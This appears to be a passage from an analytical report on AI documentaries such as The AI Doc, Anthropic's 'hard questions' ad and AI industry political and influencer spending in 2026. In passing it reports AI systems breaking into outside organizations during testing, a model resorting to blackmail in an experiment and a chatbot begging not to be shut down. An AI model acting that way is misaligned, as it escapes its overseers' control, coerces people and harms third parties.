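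These refusals affect what viewers learn about the industry. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction, while Zuckerberg had dismissed such fears. Tremper told Harris and Raskin that AI differs from asbestos and leaded gasoline because the chief executives are "pretty clear on record" that it could cause catastrophic harm. That is true of the three Roher interviewed, but it would be much harder to say of Zuckerberg or Nvidia's Jensen Huang.

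### The terms of the interviews

In Den of Geek's *The AI Doc Dreams of Making a Better Future*, Kwan says company leaders avoid documentaries because they have no incentive to speak on camera "without some sort of control over the message". So the team planned a film "even-handed enough" to include both the people most afraid of AI and those most excited about it.

This is the clearest evidence that access shaped the film. The filmmakers had already chosen to make it balanced, partly to get the companies to appear, so the companies did not have to ask. But Kwan also wanted balance because he thinks a polarized debate leads to gridlock, which benefits the people who already have power. He might have made an even-handed film even if no executives had appeared in it.

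He also recalled that some people, whom he did not name, "bristled" at appearing in the same film as their opponents. The finished film still includes both Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

None of this shows what the filmmakers promised the companies in writing. Tremper and his fellow producer Diane Becker seem to have seen a risk, since the description of their online class, Sundance Collab's *Producers Diane Becker and Ted Tremper on Making THE AI DOC*, lists "maintaining editorial independence with high-stakes documentary participants" among its topics. In their published interviews, the filmmakers neither mention nor rule out a company's right to see questions in advance, review footage or approve quotations. They could have ruled it out with a one-line statement in the credits.

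In *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, Decca Muldowney and Emily Bender (2026) cite a report in *Variety* that the public relations teams at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were impressed by the film, and say this "speaks volumes" about its lack of credibility. Bender, a linguist who argues that talk of extinction hides present harms, appears in the film and regrets it. A public relations team might like a film because it goes easy on the company or because it is fair, so its approval is weak evidence of either. The approval does suggest that the companies did not expect the film to hurt them.

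### One hour with Altman

The executives' schedules probably limited the questioning more than any contract did. The cinematographer, Lowell Meyer, says in Film Obsessive's *DP Lowell A. Meyer on The AI Doc* that Altman had only about an hour. The crew could not go back to him for a second session. With guests who had so little time, they sometimes started filming before the guest had entered the room.

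Other interviewees got more time than Altman. The filmmakers returned to many of their key interviewees several times, according to Art of the Cut's *The AI Doc*, an interview with the film's two editors. Roher could therefore learn something from one critic, put it to another and come back with a better question, but he couldn't go back to Altman if he later realized that an answer had been evasive.

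Meyer says the crew sometimes filmed Roher asking a follow-up question or reacting after an interview was over. Davis Coombe, one of the editors, says many of Roher's reactions on screen come from other moments in the same conversation, and that the team sometimes had to "franken-bite" people, or join pieces of separate answers into one statement. These techniques are common, and they gave the filmmakers a great deal of power over how Altman came across. But a follow-up question filmed after the interview can't replace a real one, because the interviewee has no chance to answer it.

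Altman's public position had changed by the time viewers saw his interview on Netflix. He told Roher that he was expecting a child in March, and he became a father in 2025, so they must have spoken between the middle of 2024 and March 2025. Altman talked mostly about abundance in that period, which was more than a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Netflix had scheduled the film for September 2026, the month when he began calling for a slower pace.

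Roher says in POV's *How The AI Doc Brings a Human Touch to an Existential Crisis* that he would have put "the same line of questioning" to Musk and Zuckerberg as to the other chief executives. Asking everyone the same questions makes their answers easy to compare, but a question about whether to have children invites a leader to describe a feeling, which nobody can check. By the time Roher met Altman, OpenAI had already broken its promise to provide computing power for work on controlling superintelligence, and a question about that promise would have had a factual answer.

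In his Verge review, *The AI Doc is an overwrought hype piece*, Pulliam-Moore (2026) calls Roher's questions to Altman and Amodei "softball". He also faults the film for seeming out of date after the companies' disputes over military contracts in early 2026. The second complaint is a little unfair, since Roher could not have asked about events that had not happened. But questions about past promises would have aged better than questions about the future.

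### Doomers, optimists and everyone else

Muldowney and Bender describe four rough groups among Roher's interviewees. He first meets people who expect catastrophe, including Yudkowsky and Harris. His wife then asks him to find some hope, so he talks to enthusiasts such as Peter Diamandis, who thinks AI will give people extraordinary powers. Next he consults people who seem able to help him navigate between the extremes. He concludes that the chief executives hold all the power, and goes to see them.

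The parts follow Roher's feelings rather than the order in which he met people. Muldowney and Bender noticed that the third part reuses footage from interviews that viewers have already seen. The editors call the parts "modules" and say they moved material among them for months. The grouping matters because viewers learn from it what the argument is about.

Bender is hard to classify as an optimist or a pessimist about AI. She does not think it is about to destroy the world or save it, and she objects to both predictions because they exaggerate what the technology can do. Pulliam-Moore thinks the film improves when journalists such as Karen Hao and whistleblowers such as Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, discuss how the companies behave. By then the film has spent two long sections on extinction and utopia, and it hurries past subjects such as the low-paid workers who label the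 companies' data.

The sorting also affects how the companies look. Pulliam-Moore lists Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, among the optimists who tell Roher that this is an ideal time to become a parent. Her brother Dario, who runs the company, appears near the end among the powerful people with hard decisions to make. A viewer could easily miss that the same company is promoting optimism about AI and warning of its dangers. Harris also benefits. Weiss-Blatt argues that the film presents him as a moderate between two camps, although he actively campaigns for one of them.

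### The last word

Coombe says the original plan may have been to spread the chief executives through the film. But the interviews took so long to get that they "felt like such a coup", and the team wanted to make the most of them. If viewers had heard from the executives throughout, he says, the film would have had nothing left in reserve. So the editors held them back, and Roher meets them at the top of what the film calls "anxiety mountain".

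Access can change a film's structure without anybody at a company asking for it, because the rarer an interview is, the more a filmmaker is tempted to treat it as a climax. Here the executives appear at the end, so critics speak before they know what Altman will say, and viewers hear him after everyone else. If the editors had spread the executives through the film, they could have cut straight from Hao's account of OpenAI to Altman's reply, and back to Hao if the reply was poor.

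However, the climax does not make the executives look good. Tremper says that Roher "essentially gets no reassurances" from them. The ending also favors the campaigners over the companies. Weiss-Blatt says the film closes with Harris's call to action and a code that sends viewers to a website, and Reality TV World counts five kinds of action that the experts recommend.

### A missing conflict of interest

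TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) makes the most direct complaint about the executives. The reviewer writes that Altman, Amodei and other company representatives have a "gigantic conflict of interest", and that the film gives their views as much credence as anyone else's "without really engaging with" that conflict. Each side speaks at length without being challenged.

The complaint is fair, because an executive's shares and funding needs are relevant to a forecast about his own product, and the film could have mentioned them in a sentence. Such a disclosure probably would not have changed many minds, since disclosure usually has small effects in experiments. The film would have done better to ask Altman how his need to raise money affects what he tells the public.

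TheWrap overstates the case, though, when it says the executives tell Roher to have a child "because everything's going to be great". TechRepublic's *New Sundance Film Examines AI Anxiety, Power, and the Future of Humanity* reports that Altman said he was not scared for a child to grow up with AI, but admitted that today's children will never be smarter than AI, which "does unsettle me a little bit". Altman answered "That is impossible" when Roher wanted to hear that everything would be fine.

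Weiss-Blatt thinks the film is biased the other way. In her view it grants too much authority to people who predict extinction, and puts Yudkowsky on the same footing as the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. She picks out several claims that Roher let pass:

| Speaker | Claim in the film | Weiss-Blatt's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Jeffrey Ladish, safety researcher | An Anthropic model learned "on its own" to blackmail someone | Researchers pressured the model and went through hundreds of prompts |
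| Connor Leahy, AI safety campaigner | Selling a sandwich is more regulated than AI | Consumer, privacy, employment and other laws already cover AI |
| Karen Hao, journalist | Data centers could leave people without drinking water | Data centers used far less water than golf courses in one Arizona county |

Weiss-Blatt's objections vary in strength. Researchers can build a situation that makes blackmail likely without teaching a model to blackmail people, so Ladish's answer could be accurate and still mislead. Leahy was comparing sandwiches with the development of AI, while most of the laws Weiss-Blatt lists govern how companies use it. The golf courses show that data centers are a small part of one county's water demand, but this doesn't rule out that they could strain a town's supply. A single follow-up question would have helped in each case, and this is true even though Weiss-Blatt, who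 writes a newsletter called "AI Panic", has a position of her own to defend.

Her examples also make the gentle questioning look more like Roher's general method than a special favor to the executives. If he had gone easy on Altman to keep his cooperation, we would expect him to be tougher on people whose cooperation was easier to get. Ladish, Leahy and Hao were easier to get than Altman, but they went unchallenged too. Muldowney and Bender give a similar example of an interviewee who claims, without correction, that AI can make images "from scratch", when it depends on enormous collections of existing ones. Access may still have influenced this method, because a film that promised everyone a fair hearing was easier for an executive to join.

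Roher has since told Toronto Life that Altman was the scariest of the executives and that his views on how companies release AI were "insufficient". He compared the chief executives to "mean girls gossiping in the cafeteria", though he liked Hassabis. Kwan told Den of Geek that people should not trust the big technology companies "as they stand right now". Neither man seems to be protecting a relationship. But people who saw only the film had to judge Altman by his answers, without knowing Roher's opinion of him.

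### The case for putting leaders on camera

Many critics liked the film. ScreenAnarchy's *THE AI DOC* (2026) called it timely, personal and "must-see". Tallerico (2026), in *AI Doc Sundance Documentary Review*, praised it for trying to start a conversation instead of drawing conclusions, but wished Roher had asked harder questions about wealth, since the people who promise every child an AI tutor rarely explain who will pay for it. Silverstein admired how the directors "sit inside" the contradictions without taking sides, while TheWrap disliked much the same approach. Sundance had an interest in praising the film because it had chosen it for the festival.

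The favorable reviewers have a good argument. Most people will never read a prospectus or a safety policy, but in a film they can at least watch the person responsible try to answer. The head of OpenAI told a worried father who asked him an ordinary question, "That is impossible," meaning that he couldn't promise things would turn out well. This plain answer went against his interest in reassuring customers. A harsher interviewer might have got a more guarded answer, or no interview.

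Filmed answers also let viewers compare what leaders say at different times. In a scene quoted in *Sam Altman turned down a documentary’s requests to talk* (Liedtke, 2026), Amodei tells Roher that "this train isn't going to stop" and that anyone who steps in front of it will "get squished". By September 2026 he was calling for a slowdown. These positions are not quite contradictory, because he still rejects a pause, but someone who has seen the film can reasonably ask what persuaded him that a slowdown was possible.

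The film's effect on viewers is much less certain. Kwan told Focus Features about a high school student who used ChatGPT heavily and began to question that habit after a screening. This is one anecdote, and a distributor is likely to publish the encouraging ones. Roher was no calmer after two years of interviews and a theatrical release. "I'm really scared," he said in October, according to Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026).

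### Making a film without the leaders

Adam Bhala Lough also wanted to interview Altman. He emailed and called for months without success, and when he went to OpenAI's San Francisco offices, someone apparently escorted him off the grounds, according to Fortune (2026). For *Deepfaking Sam Altman*, he hired an engineer in India to build a chatbot that looks and talks like Altman, and made it the main character. He got the idea after OpenAI released a voice that sounded like Scarlett Johansson, who had turned the company down.

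In the film, "Sam Bot" begs Lough not to destroy it. The scenes may teach viewers something about how chatbots manipulate people, but they are not evidence of what Altman believes, since the chatbot produced every word. A leader who refuses to appear therefore gives up the chance to answer criticism but also avoids creating a record that people can later hold against him.

Valerie Veatch did not need access to company leaders to make *Ghost in the Machine*, which premiered at Sundance alongside *The AI Doc*. Her film also began with a company's invitation, when OpenAI asked her and other artists to test its video generator, Sora. The racist and sexist results horrified her. When she raised the problem, the response amounted to "Don't ask these questions," she says in the Sundance Institute's *“Ghost in the Machine” Is a Documentary*. She funded the film herself and interviewed about three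 dozen experts from many fields. It traces the ideas behind AI back through the history of statistics to eugenics, the movement to breed supposedly better humans.

Veatch owed the companies nothing, so she could follow a subject that no chief executive would have chosen. Muldowney and Bender think her film is far better researched than Roher's, though Bender is not a neutral judge, since she appears in both films and shares the outlook of Veatch's. One reviewer called Veatch's film already behind the times. Muldowney and Bender reply that history does not expire because companies have adopted a new marketing strategy. They are right about the history, but claims about what AI can do go out of date.

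A film made independently of the companies can also be incomplete. Veatch, like Roher, chose her interviewees, and a viewer who saw only *Ghost in the Machine* would learn little about why extinction worries researchers who have no company to promote.

### Converts and insiders

Nick Holt took another approach in *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About*, which premiered at the Tribeca Festival in New York in June 2026. According to Weitzman's (2026) review in TheWrap, Holt interviewed scientists, programmers and entrepreneurs who helped create AI and have since changed their minds about it. The film opens with Geoffrey Hinton, who says his main mission now is to warn people.

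Hinton left Google in 2023 and can speak without a company's permission, and he knows the technology as well as anyone. Speakers like him offer much of the expertise of Altman or Hassabis with less conflict of interest. People who have changed their minds are also persuasive because they contradict expectations. But filmmakers who look for such people will find them, and the resulting film can't show how many of their colleagues considered the same evidence and didn't change their minds.

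For *The Thinking Game*, by contrast, director Greg Kohs filmed inside Google DeepMind for about five years, following Hassabis and the team that used AI to predict the shapes of proteins. The film premiered at Tribeca in 2024, and Google DeepMind released it free on its own YouTube channel in November 2025.

Who paid for the production is less clear. If Google did, *The Thinking Game* belongs with the advertisements and other messages that companies buy. If Kohs raised the money elsewhere, the company may simply have liked his film. In either case, a company is unlikely to give away a documentary that embarrasses it, so the films on its channel will tend to be flattering even if every director worked freely.

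Long access also makes a director more dependent on the company than a single interview does. Roher had little to lose once his hour with Altman was over. A director three years into a five-year project can lose the film if the company withdraws its permission, and knows it. In return, the director can record arguments, failures and surprises that nobody would reveal in an hour-long interview. The important question is then whether the company can prevent the audience from seeing them.

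### *Artificial* and the owners of studios

Filmmakers can make a drama without the cooperation of the people it portrays, but they still need a studio. Luca Guadagnino's *Artificial* is about OpenAI and stars Andrew Garfield as a scheming Altman. Its hero is Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who tries almost alone to stop something he has come to fear. Amazon MGM Studios backed the $40 million production and then dropped it. Neon, an American distributor, acquired the rights, and the film premiered at the New York Film Festival in the fall of 2026.

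Bogen (2026), in *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else*, writes that Amazon MGM's executives shelved the film because of the company's extensive business ties with OpenAI and Altman. He states this as fact in a sentence that cites nobody at the studio. The ties are real, but they don't establish why the executives shelved the film. Studios also drop finished films because they expect them to lose money, dislike them or fear a lawsuit, and a drama about living people carries some legal risk. Bogen reports that Netflix, A24 and Focus Features stayed away from the project too.

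Even Amazon's financial interest is mixed, because it has also invested billions of dollars in Anthropic. A film that damaged Altman's reputation might hurt one of its interests and help another. Only the studio's internal messages, or a detailed account from someone involved, could show what influenced the decision.

Whatever the reason was, the case raises a problem about ownership. As technology companies buy studios and streaming services, more films about AI will need approval from a business that profits from AI. *Artificial* reached an audience because a distributor outside that group wanted it. A smaller film, without a famous director and star, might not have found such a distributor.

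| Film | Funding | Access to company leaders | Editorial control | Extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The AI Doc* | Financiers unclear | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis; about an hour with Altman | Filmmakers edited it; terms agreed with the companies unclear | Central, set against hopes of abundance |
| *Deepfaking Sam Altman* | Unclear | None; Altman ignored requests | Lough, with some pressure from producers | Secondary to how a chatbot manipulates people |
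| *Ghost in the Machine* | Veatch | Not sought; outside experts instead | Veatch | Treats promises of superhuman AI as a sales pitch |
| *AI: Probably Nothing to Worry About* | Unclear | Founders of the field who changed their minds | Unclear | Prominent, beginning with Hinton's warning |
| *The Thinking Game* | Unclear; Google DeepMind distributed it on YouTube | About five years inside DeepMind | Unclear | Secondary to scientific discovery |
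| *Artificial* | Amazon MGM backed it; Neon acquired it | Not needed for a drama | Guadagnino directed; Amazon MGM chose not to release it | A fictionalized warning about OpenAI's course |

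## Safety messages that companies pay for

A company that pays for a message can control its content, which it can't do with someone else's documentary. In July 2026 Anthropic broadcast a film about public fears of AI during the World Cup, under its own name. Other AI industry money funded messages to voters that year through committees with names like Jobs and Democracy PAC. Some of that money went to parents on Instagram, who told their followers that a video was an advertisement but not who had paid for it.

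### Anthropic's "hard questions" film

Anthropic's ad opens on a burning house. A voice asks, "Can AI be trusted?" over what looks like surveillance footage in which software scans every face in a crowd. Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" and the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones (Landymore, 2026, *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*). Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions* quotes more of the script, in which speakers wonder how to make sure AI benefits most people and what work would mean if AI took almost all the jobs. About halfway through, the questions turn hopeful. One speaker asks whether AI could make her "a better teacher and a better mom", and another imagines cures for diseases. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions."

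The suggestion that AI could kill people comes from the picture of the cemetery. Unlike Evan Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade, the picture has no probability, date or mechanism, so nobody can check it or hold Anthropic to it. A viewer may be frightened without learning what the company thinks will happen.

Anthropic explained its purpose in *Inviting hard questions* (9 July 2026). "People have a lot of hard questions about AI," it wrote. "It's our job to address them." The company had already surveyed the public and run focus groups, and it invited people to send in questions. It promised to "publicly track and report the specific actions" it was taking, and to be clear about where it might fall short.

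The commercial aired that weekend during the quarterfinal between Argentina and Switzerland, and people began mocking it online. One viral post said the thinking behind it was that whenever someone raises the question of stopping a dangerous superintelligence, "we show 300 American gravestones for half a second." Sam Altman wrote, "i thought this was satire." He was not a neutral critic, because Anthropic's previous commercials had made fun of OpenAI for bringing advertisements to ChatGPT and won the Film Grand Prix at the Cannes Lions advertising festival in June. Two months after mocking the film, Altman told the public that AI companies needed to slow down.

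The film has a reasonable defense. Most people who watch a World Cup match will never read a 20,000-word essay by Dario Amodei, and a company with something to sell could have shown them only the cures. Jeff Beer, the Fast Company editor who criticized the campaign, called its questions compelling and thought everyone who uses a chatbot should ask them. He also described a trap for AI companies, because a cheerful commercial trivializes the dangers and a serious one looks insincere. He thought people were reacting more to what AI companies do than to the film. Anthropic was also open about being the sponsor, which let viewers discount the message immediately, as many did.

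People who post about a commercial are a small and unusual part of its audience, so their mockery does not show that the film failed. It also doesn't settle whether the film was a sales pitch. Michael Serazio found that AI commercials mostly sell empowerment and efficiency, so one that begins with a fire and a graveyard is unusual. But the second half turns to those usual themes, and a viewer who accepts the whole film will conclude that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is the company to trust with it.

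### Who would hit the brakes

Anthropic could have partly answered its most frightening question by saying that in February it had replaced its commitment to pause with a much narrower one. In a June blog post quoted by Fast Company Middle East, the company argued that the world would benefit from being able to slow or briefly halt work on the most advanced models, which implies that the world could not yet do so.

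The US government had some power to intervene and had just used it on Anthropic. A video published with Baeza Garcia's *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (2026) reports that the government lifted export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models after the company added safeguards. But export controls are meant to keep technology from foreign buyers, so they are poorly suited to stopping a company from training or using a dangerous model in the US.

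Anthropic gave its own answer on 21 July, twelve days after it announced the film. It wrote that governments should "ultimately have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. A truthful reply to the voice in the film would therefore have been that nobody could be relied on to hit the brakes, that Anthropic had stopped promising to do so alone, and that it wanted the government to be able to. This reply would have fitted in a few lines at the end of the film and, unlike the gravestones, would have told viewers something that went against the company's interest.

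Blocking deployment would not cover every danger either. The Claude models that broke into outside organizations that summer did so during testing.

### The promised progress report

Anthropic has published some of the reporting it promised. The campaign's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, has recordings of people Anthropic met around the United States and a link marked "See our progress so far." In one recording, Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years for a diagnosis, asks whether AI could speed up diagnosis. The fullest account is Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, part of a planned annual series. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, says in the foreword that the company owes the public "an honest accounting" and does not expect anyone to take its progress on faith.

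Anthropic organized its *Public Benefit Report* around five goals it had set for itself, not around the questions that people sent in. Two concern safety: solving the technical problems, and making safe practice universal with the backing of law. They fill about half of the twelve pages of assessment. The other three are about democracy, prosperity and sharing the benefits. The hard-questions campaign doesn't appear in the table of contents or on the report's web page. A reader looking for the answer about the brakes would have to guess that it belonged under the second goal.

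Anthropic has reported on its progress, but it has not clearly matched its actions to the public's questions, which the July promise seemed to offer. It could do this with a simple list of each common question, what it had done about it, and what it had failed to do. Anthropic also assesses its own progress. The report closes with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which the founders and employees can together overrule.

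### How company money reaches a campaign ad

Political money often passes through several organizations before it pays for an advertisement. A company or executive can give to a 501(c)(4), or social welfare organization, a type of US nonprofit that does not have to publish its donors' names. The nonprofit can then give to a super PAC, a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The super PAC has to publish its donors' names, but it can list the nonprofit, so the original donor may never be named. Campaign reformers call such money "dark money".

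Two networks dominated AI spending in the 2026 midterm elections. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025, wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state rules. Public First Action, a nonprofit with three allied super PACs, wants stronger safeguards.

| | Leading the Future | Public First Action |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Super PAC | 501(c)(4) nonprofit |
| Main known donors | Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; their firm | Anthropic, $40 million |
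| Total the network says it has raised | Over $140 million | Over $80 million before Anthropic's second gift |
| Money passed to super PACs by the fall | $20 million to Think Big (for Democrats) and $20 million to American Mission (for Republicans) | $24.3 million to three super PACs |

The announced totals come from two Axios reports, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. The information on transfers comes from election filings that Koltai (2026) examined for the research group Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*.

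The Brockmans gave their own money to Leading the Future, so it is imprecise to call the network "OpenAI-funded", as some critics do. Still, OpenAI's president was paying to oppose strict regulation while its chief executive warned the public about losing control of AI. Brockman dropped a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because of a revolt among OpenAI's staff, according to *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026).

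### What Anthropic's $40 million could buy

Anthropic announced its first $20 million for Public First Action on 12 February 2026. It said that "vast resources" were going to groups opposed to AI safeguards, and that effective rules would mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. Bloomberg reported the gift that day under the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026).

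The headline was wrong, because Anthropic had barred the group from using the money to influence federal elections. Its announcement did not mention this restriction. The company disclosed it only after a reporter asked whether the gift complied with the law that forbids government contractors to make political contributions, according to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the earlier stories. Transformer argued that the confusion probably helped the group, because politicians thought it had a rich company behind it and so might feel safer supporting regulation.

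When Anthropic gave another $20 million on 21 July, it said that neither gift could be used to support or oppose any candidate. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the network's super PAC, without that restriction.

The restriction matters less than it seems, because money given for one purpose frees other money for another. Politics cannot be the primary activity of a 501(c)(4), which lawyers usually take to mean that it must make up less than half of the group's spending. Suppose a group has $40 million from donors who don't mind how it is spent. It could spend a little under $20 million on elections. If a company gives it another $40 million for public education, the group can spend nearly all of the original $40 million on elections and still stay under half. Transformer noted that the practical limit may be lower, but Anthropic's gifts could have increased Public First Action's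 election spending even if none of that money paid for campaign ads.

Most of the group's other donors are unknown. It said it had raised over $80 million when Anthropic had given $20 million, so at least $60 million came from others. Because Leading the Future is a super PAC, it discloses more about its donors, but it discloses less about whom it pays. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) that Think Big and American Mission had sent over 90% of their spending through new Delaware companies with no public presence, as Birnbaum (2026) reported for Bloomberg. By late October the network had sent more than $30 million through such companies, according to a summary of The Intercept's findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The complaint is an allegation, and Leading the Future did not respond to The Intercept.

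### Ads that leave out AI

Many of the resulting advertisements had nothing to do with AI. Koltai investigated more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future funded Think Big, which praised a Utah Democrat who "fought back against MAGA", and American Mission, which promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Public First's super PACs backed a Republican and a Democrat in Texas with opposite messages about Trump. None of these four advertisements mentioned AI. A story carried by ArcaMax quotes another AI-funded ad, for an Oregon congresswoman: "Standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs, Val Hoyle doesn't back down."

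Leading the Future had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since most voters think AI is moving too fast. Public First held the more popular position but often avoided it too, probably because both networks were trying to influence politicians more than voters. Candidates know who paid for an ad that helps them, and politicians who oppose the sponsor can imagine being its next target. Cryptocurrency companies used this method in 2024, when they raised a huge fund and spent it to reward allies and punish critics. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving to candidates open to AI regulation because he feared a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity" would silence them.

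If that is how the money works, some of it can have an effect without being spent. Together, the two networks announced more than $220 million, roughly three times the election spending that trackers recorded for all the AI super PACs. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) puts that spending at $79 million across 68 seats, and a tracker cited in *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts it at $72.3 million. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (Campaign Legal Center, 2026) gives a much higher figure, $180 million, but it counts what AI companies, executives and investors gave to super PACs and dark money groups, including Anthropic's restricted gifts.

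Public First Action did talk about AI in some of its own advertising. In one campaign, it said New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and told viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". This may count as education under the tax rules because nobody in the ad tells viewers how to vote, though Gottheimer's opponents could reasonably disagree.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. Stan's figures are slightly higher, with about $15 million from Public First for Bores and over $8.1 million from Leading the Future against him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety.

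In November Leading the Future lost all three competitive races it entered. Public First's Democrats won, while most of its Republicans lost. Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats that night, and Gage warns that it's hard to separate the effect of AI money from the party's wider gains. By Gage's count, groups that favor regulation spent $44.4 million, compared with $27.9 million from those that oppose it. Transformer had predicted earlier in the year that supporters of AI safety might be badly outspent. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

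### The $5,000 video

Leading the Future also has a nonprofit arm, Build American AI, which reached people through creators they already followed. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) quotes at length from an investigation by Taylor Lorenz in WIRED. The group campaigns against large technology companies, and its headline overstates the evidence, but the WIRED passages are specific.

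SM4, an influencer marketing agency, offered creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video. Lorenz learned of the campaign because the agency invited her to join, and several other creators confirmed receiving similar offers. An SM4 staff member said the client wanted creators to mention China and "why beating China is so important". The sample script had a parent say that if China won, it could "get personal data from me and my kids" and take American jobs.

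This safety message warns of danger from Chinese companies' AI and presents faster progress by American companies as the remedy. A parent who found it persuasive might conclude that a state safety law puts children at risk. Build American AI's other advertising also appealed to competition with China. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March on ads that asked people to help "beat China" by entering their contact details, and it then described the 500,000 who did as "grassroots" supporters.

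Two of the creators Lorenz named made videos that were gentler than the script. Megan Linke, who posts about family life and children's sports, explained how AI keeps her organized and added that "it's important we keep building it here in the US". Uche Madson told 412,000 Instagram followers that America should invest in AI to lead in innovation and jobs. Both labeled their posts as advertisements, so the Tech Oversight Project's phrase "undisclosed influencer ads" is only half right. But neither said that the client was Build American AI, and a follower might well have assumed it was some other company, such as the maker of a family scheduling app.

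Followers would have learned little even from the client's name, because Build American AI does not publish its donors. It had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, which links it indirectly to Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz, but nobody outside the group knows whether an AI company has paid it directly.

### When a nonprofit pays for the warning

People who want to stop superintelligence also pay creators. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a nonprofit based in Britain, drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. One of ControlAI's paid collaborations with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science program SciShow drew 1.8 million. Its collaborations have had titles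 like "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You."

ControlAI does not sell AI models, so its campaign helps separate the problems that come with any payment from those that arise only when an AI company pays. One problem that clearly comes with any payment is that viewers may confuse the sponsor's views with the presenter's. Hank Green, the host who made the SciShow deal, said he took the various views of AI seriously but leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". He wanted his viewers to hear a range of opinions, and he had interviewed critics of AI hype on his own channel without a sponsor. His attitude is defensible, but a viewer who trusted the episode because Green presented it could easily have thought he was as alarmed as ControlAI.

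Payment also affects which subjects creators cover. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects and planned to spend $100,000 a month on content about AI safety. A fellowship in Berkeley required experienced creators to devote 60% of their output to AI's effects on society for eight weeks. One of them had previously made videos about romance novels. Sponsors can change what gets covered without telling creators what to conclude. If enough sponsors want videos about AI catastrophe, creators will make more of them and fewer about other subjects.

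However, creators can exaggerate without a sponsor. Drew Spartz made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deep in the research paper, and then it drew 10 million views. If ControlAI stopped paying creators, those who depend on views for income would still have a reason to choose the most frightening word the evidence allows.

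When an AI company pays for a safety message, it has a financial interest in what viewers do afterward. If Anthropic had paid for the SciShow episode and Green had read the same script, the arguments would be equally good or bad, but viewers would have to wonder what the sponsor had left out, such as Anthropic's decision to drop its pause promise. They might also leave with a better opinion of Claude. ControlAI can criticize every AI company by name without losing a customer. It has its own interest, since fear may bring in donations. But its donors would have no reason to keep giving if they came to think the danger was small, whereas an AI company can profit from people who are delighted by AI as well as from people who are frightened of it.

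Nonprofit and company money are not completely separate. Two of the AI safety movement's most influential donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, were early investors in Anthropic. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said advocates were not trying to help the companies but that many risked being "too cozy" with them. These ties don't make every sponsored video a message from Anthropic, but knowing that a nonprofit paid for a video doesn't fully establish who benefits from it.

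### US disclosure rules

American law treats the same sentence differently depending on who says it, where, and whether it promotes a product, a candidate or a policy.

A commercial such as Anthropic's is the simplest case. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive advertising, and broadcasters must identify who paid for sponsored content. When a company's name is on its own commercial, viewers already know who paid for it.

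An ad from a super PAC must name the committee that paid for it and state that no candidate authorized it. Federal law does not require the ad to name the committee's donors, so a voter sees "Jobs and Democracy PAC" and has to look up the rest. Groups that spend $10,000 or more for or against a candidate must report it within 48 hours, and in the last 20 days before an election they must report $1,000 or more within 24 hours, according to PaidForPolitics' *Late money*. These reports quickly show what a group has spent, but the source of its money may appear only in a later filing, or never if the money passed through a nonprofit.

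Ads about issues face looser rules. A television ad that names a federal candidate shortly before an election can trigger a report to the FEC even if it doesn't tell anyone how to vote, but the same ad on YouTube or Instagram generally does not.

Under the FTC's endorsement guides, creators who promote products must clearly disclose any "material connection" to the seller, meaning a payment or other tie that could affect how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. But the guides cover the selling of goods and services, and Build American AI was promoting a policy. The FTC also has little authority over nonprofits. The FEC has no rule specifically requiring creators to tell followers when a political group has paid them, and videos like Linke's and Madson's, which supported no candidate, would be largely outside its authority anyway.

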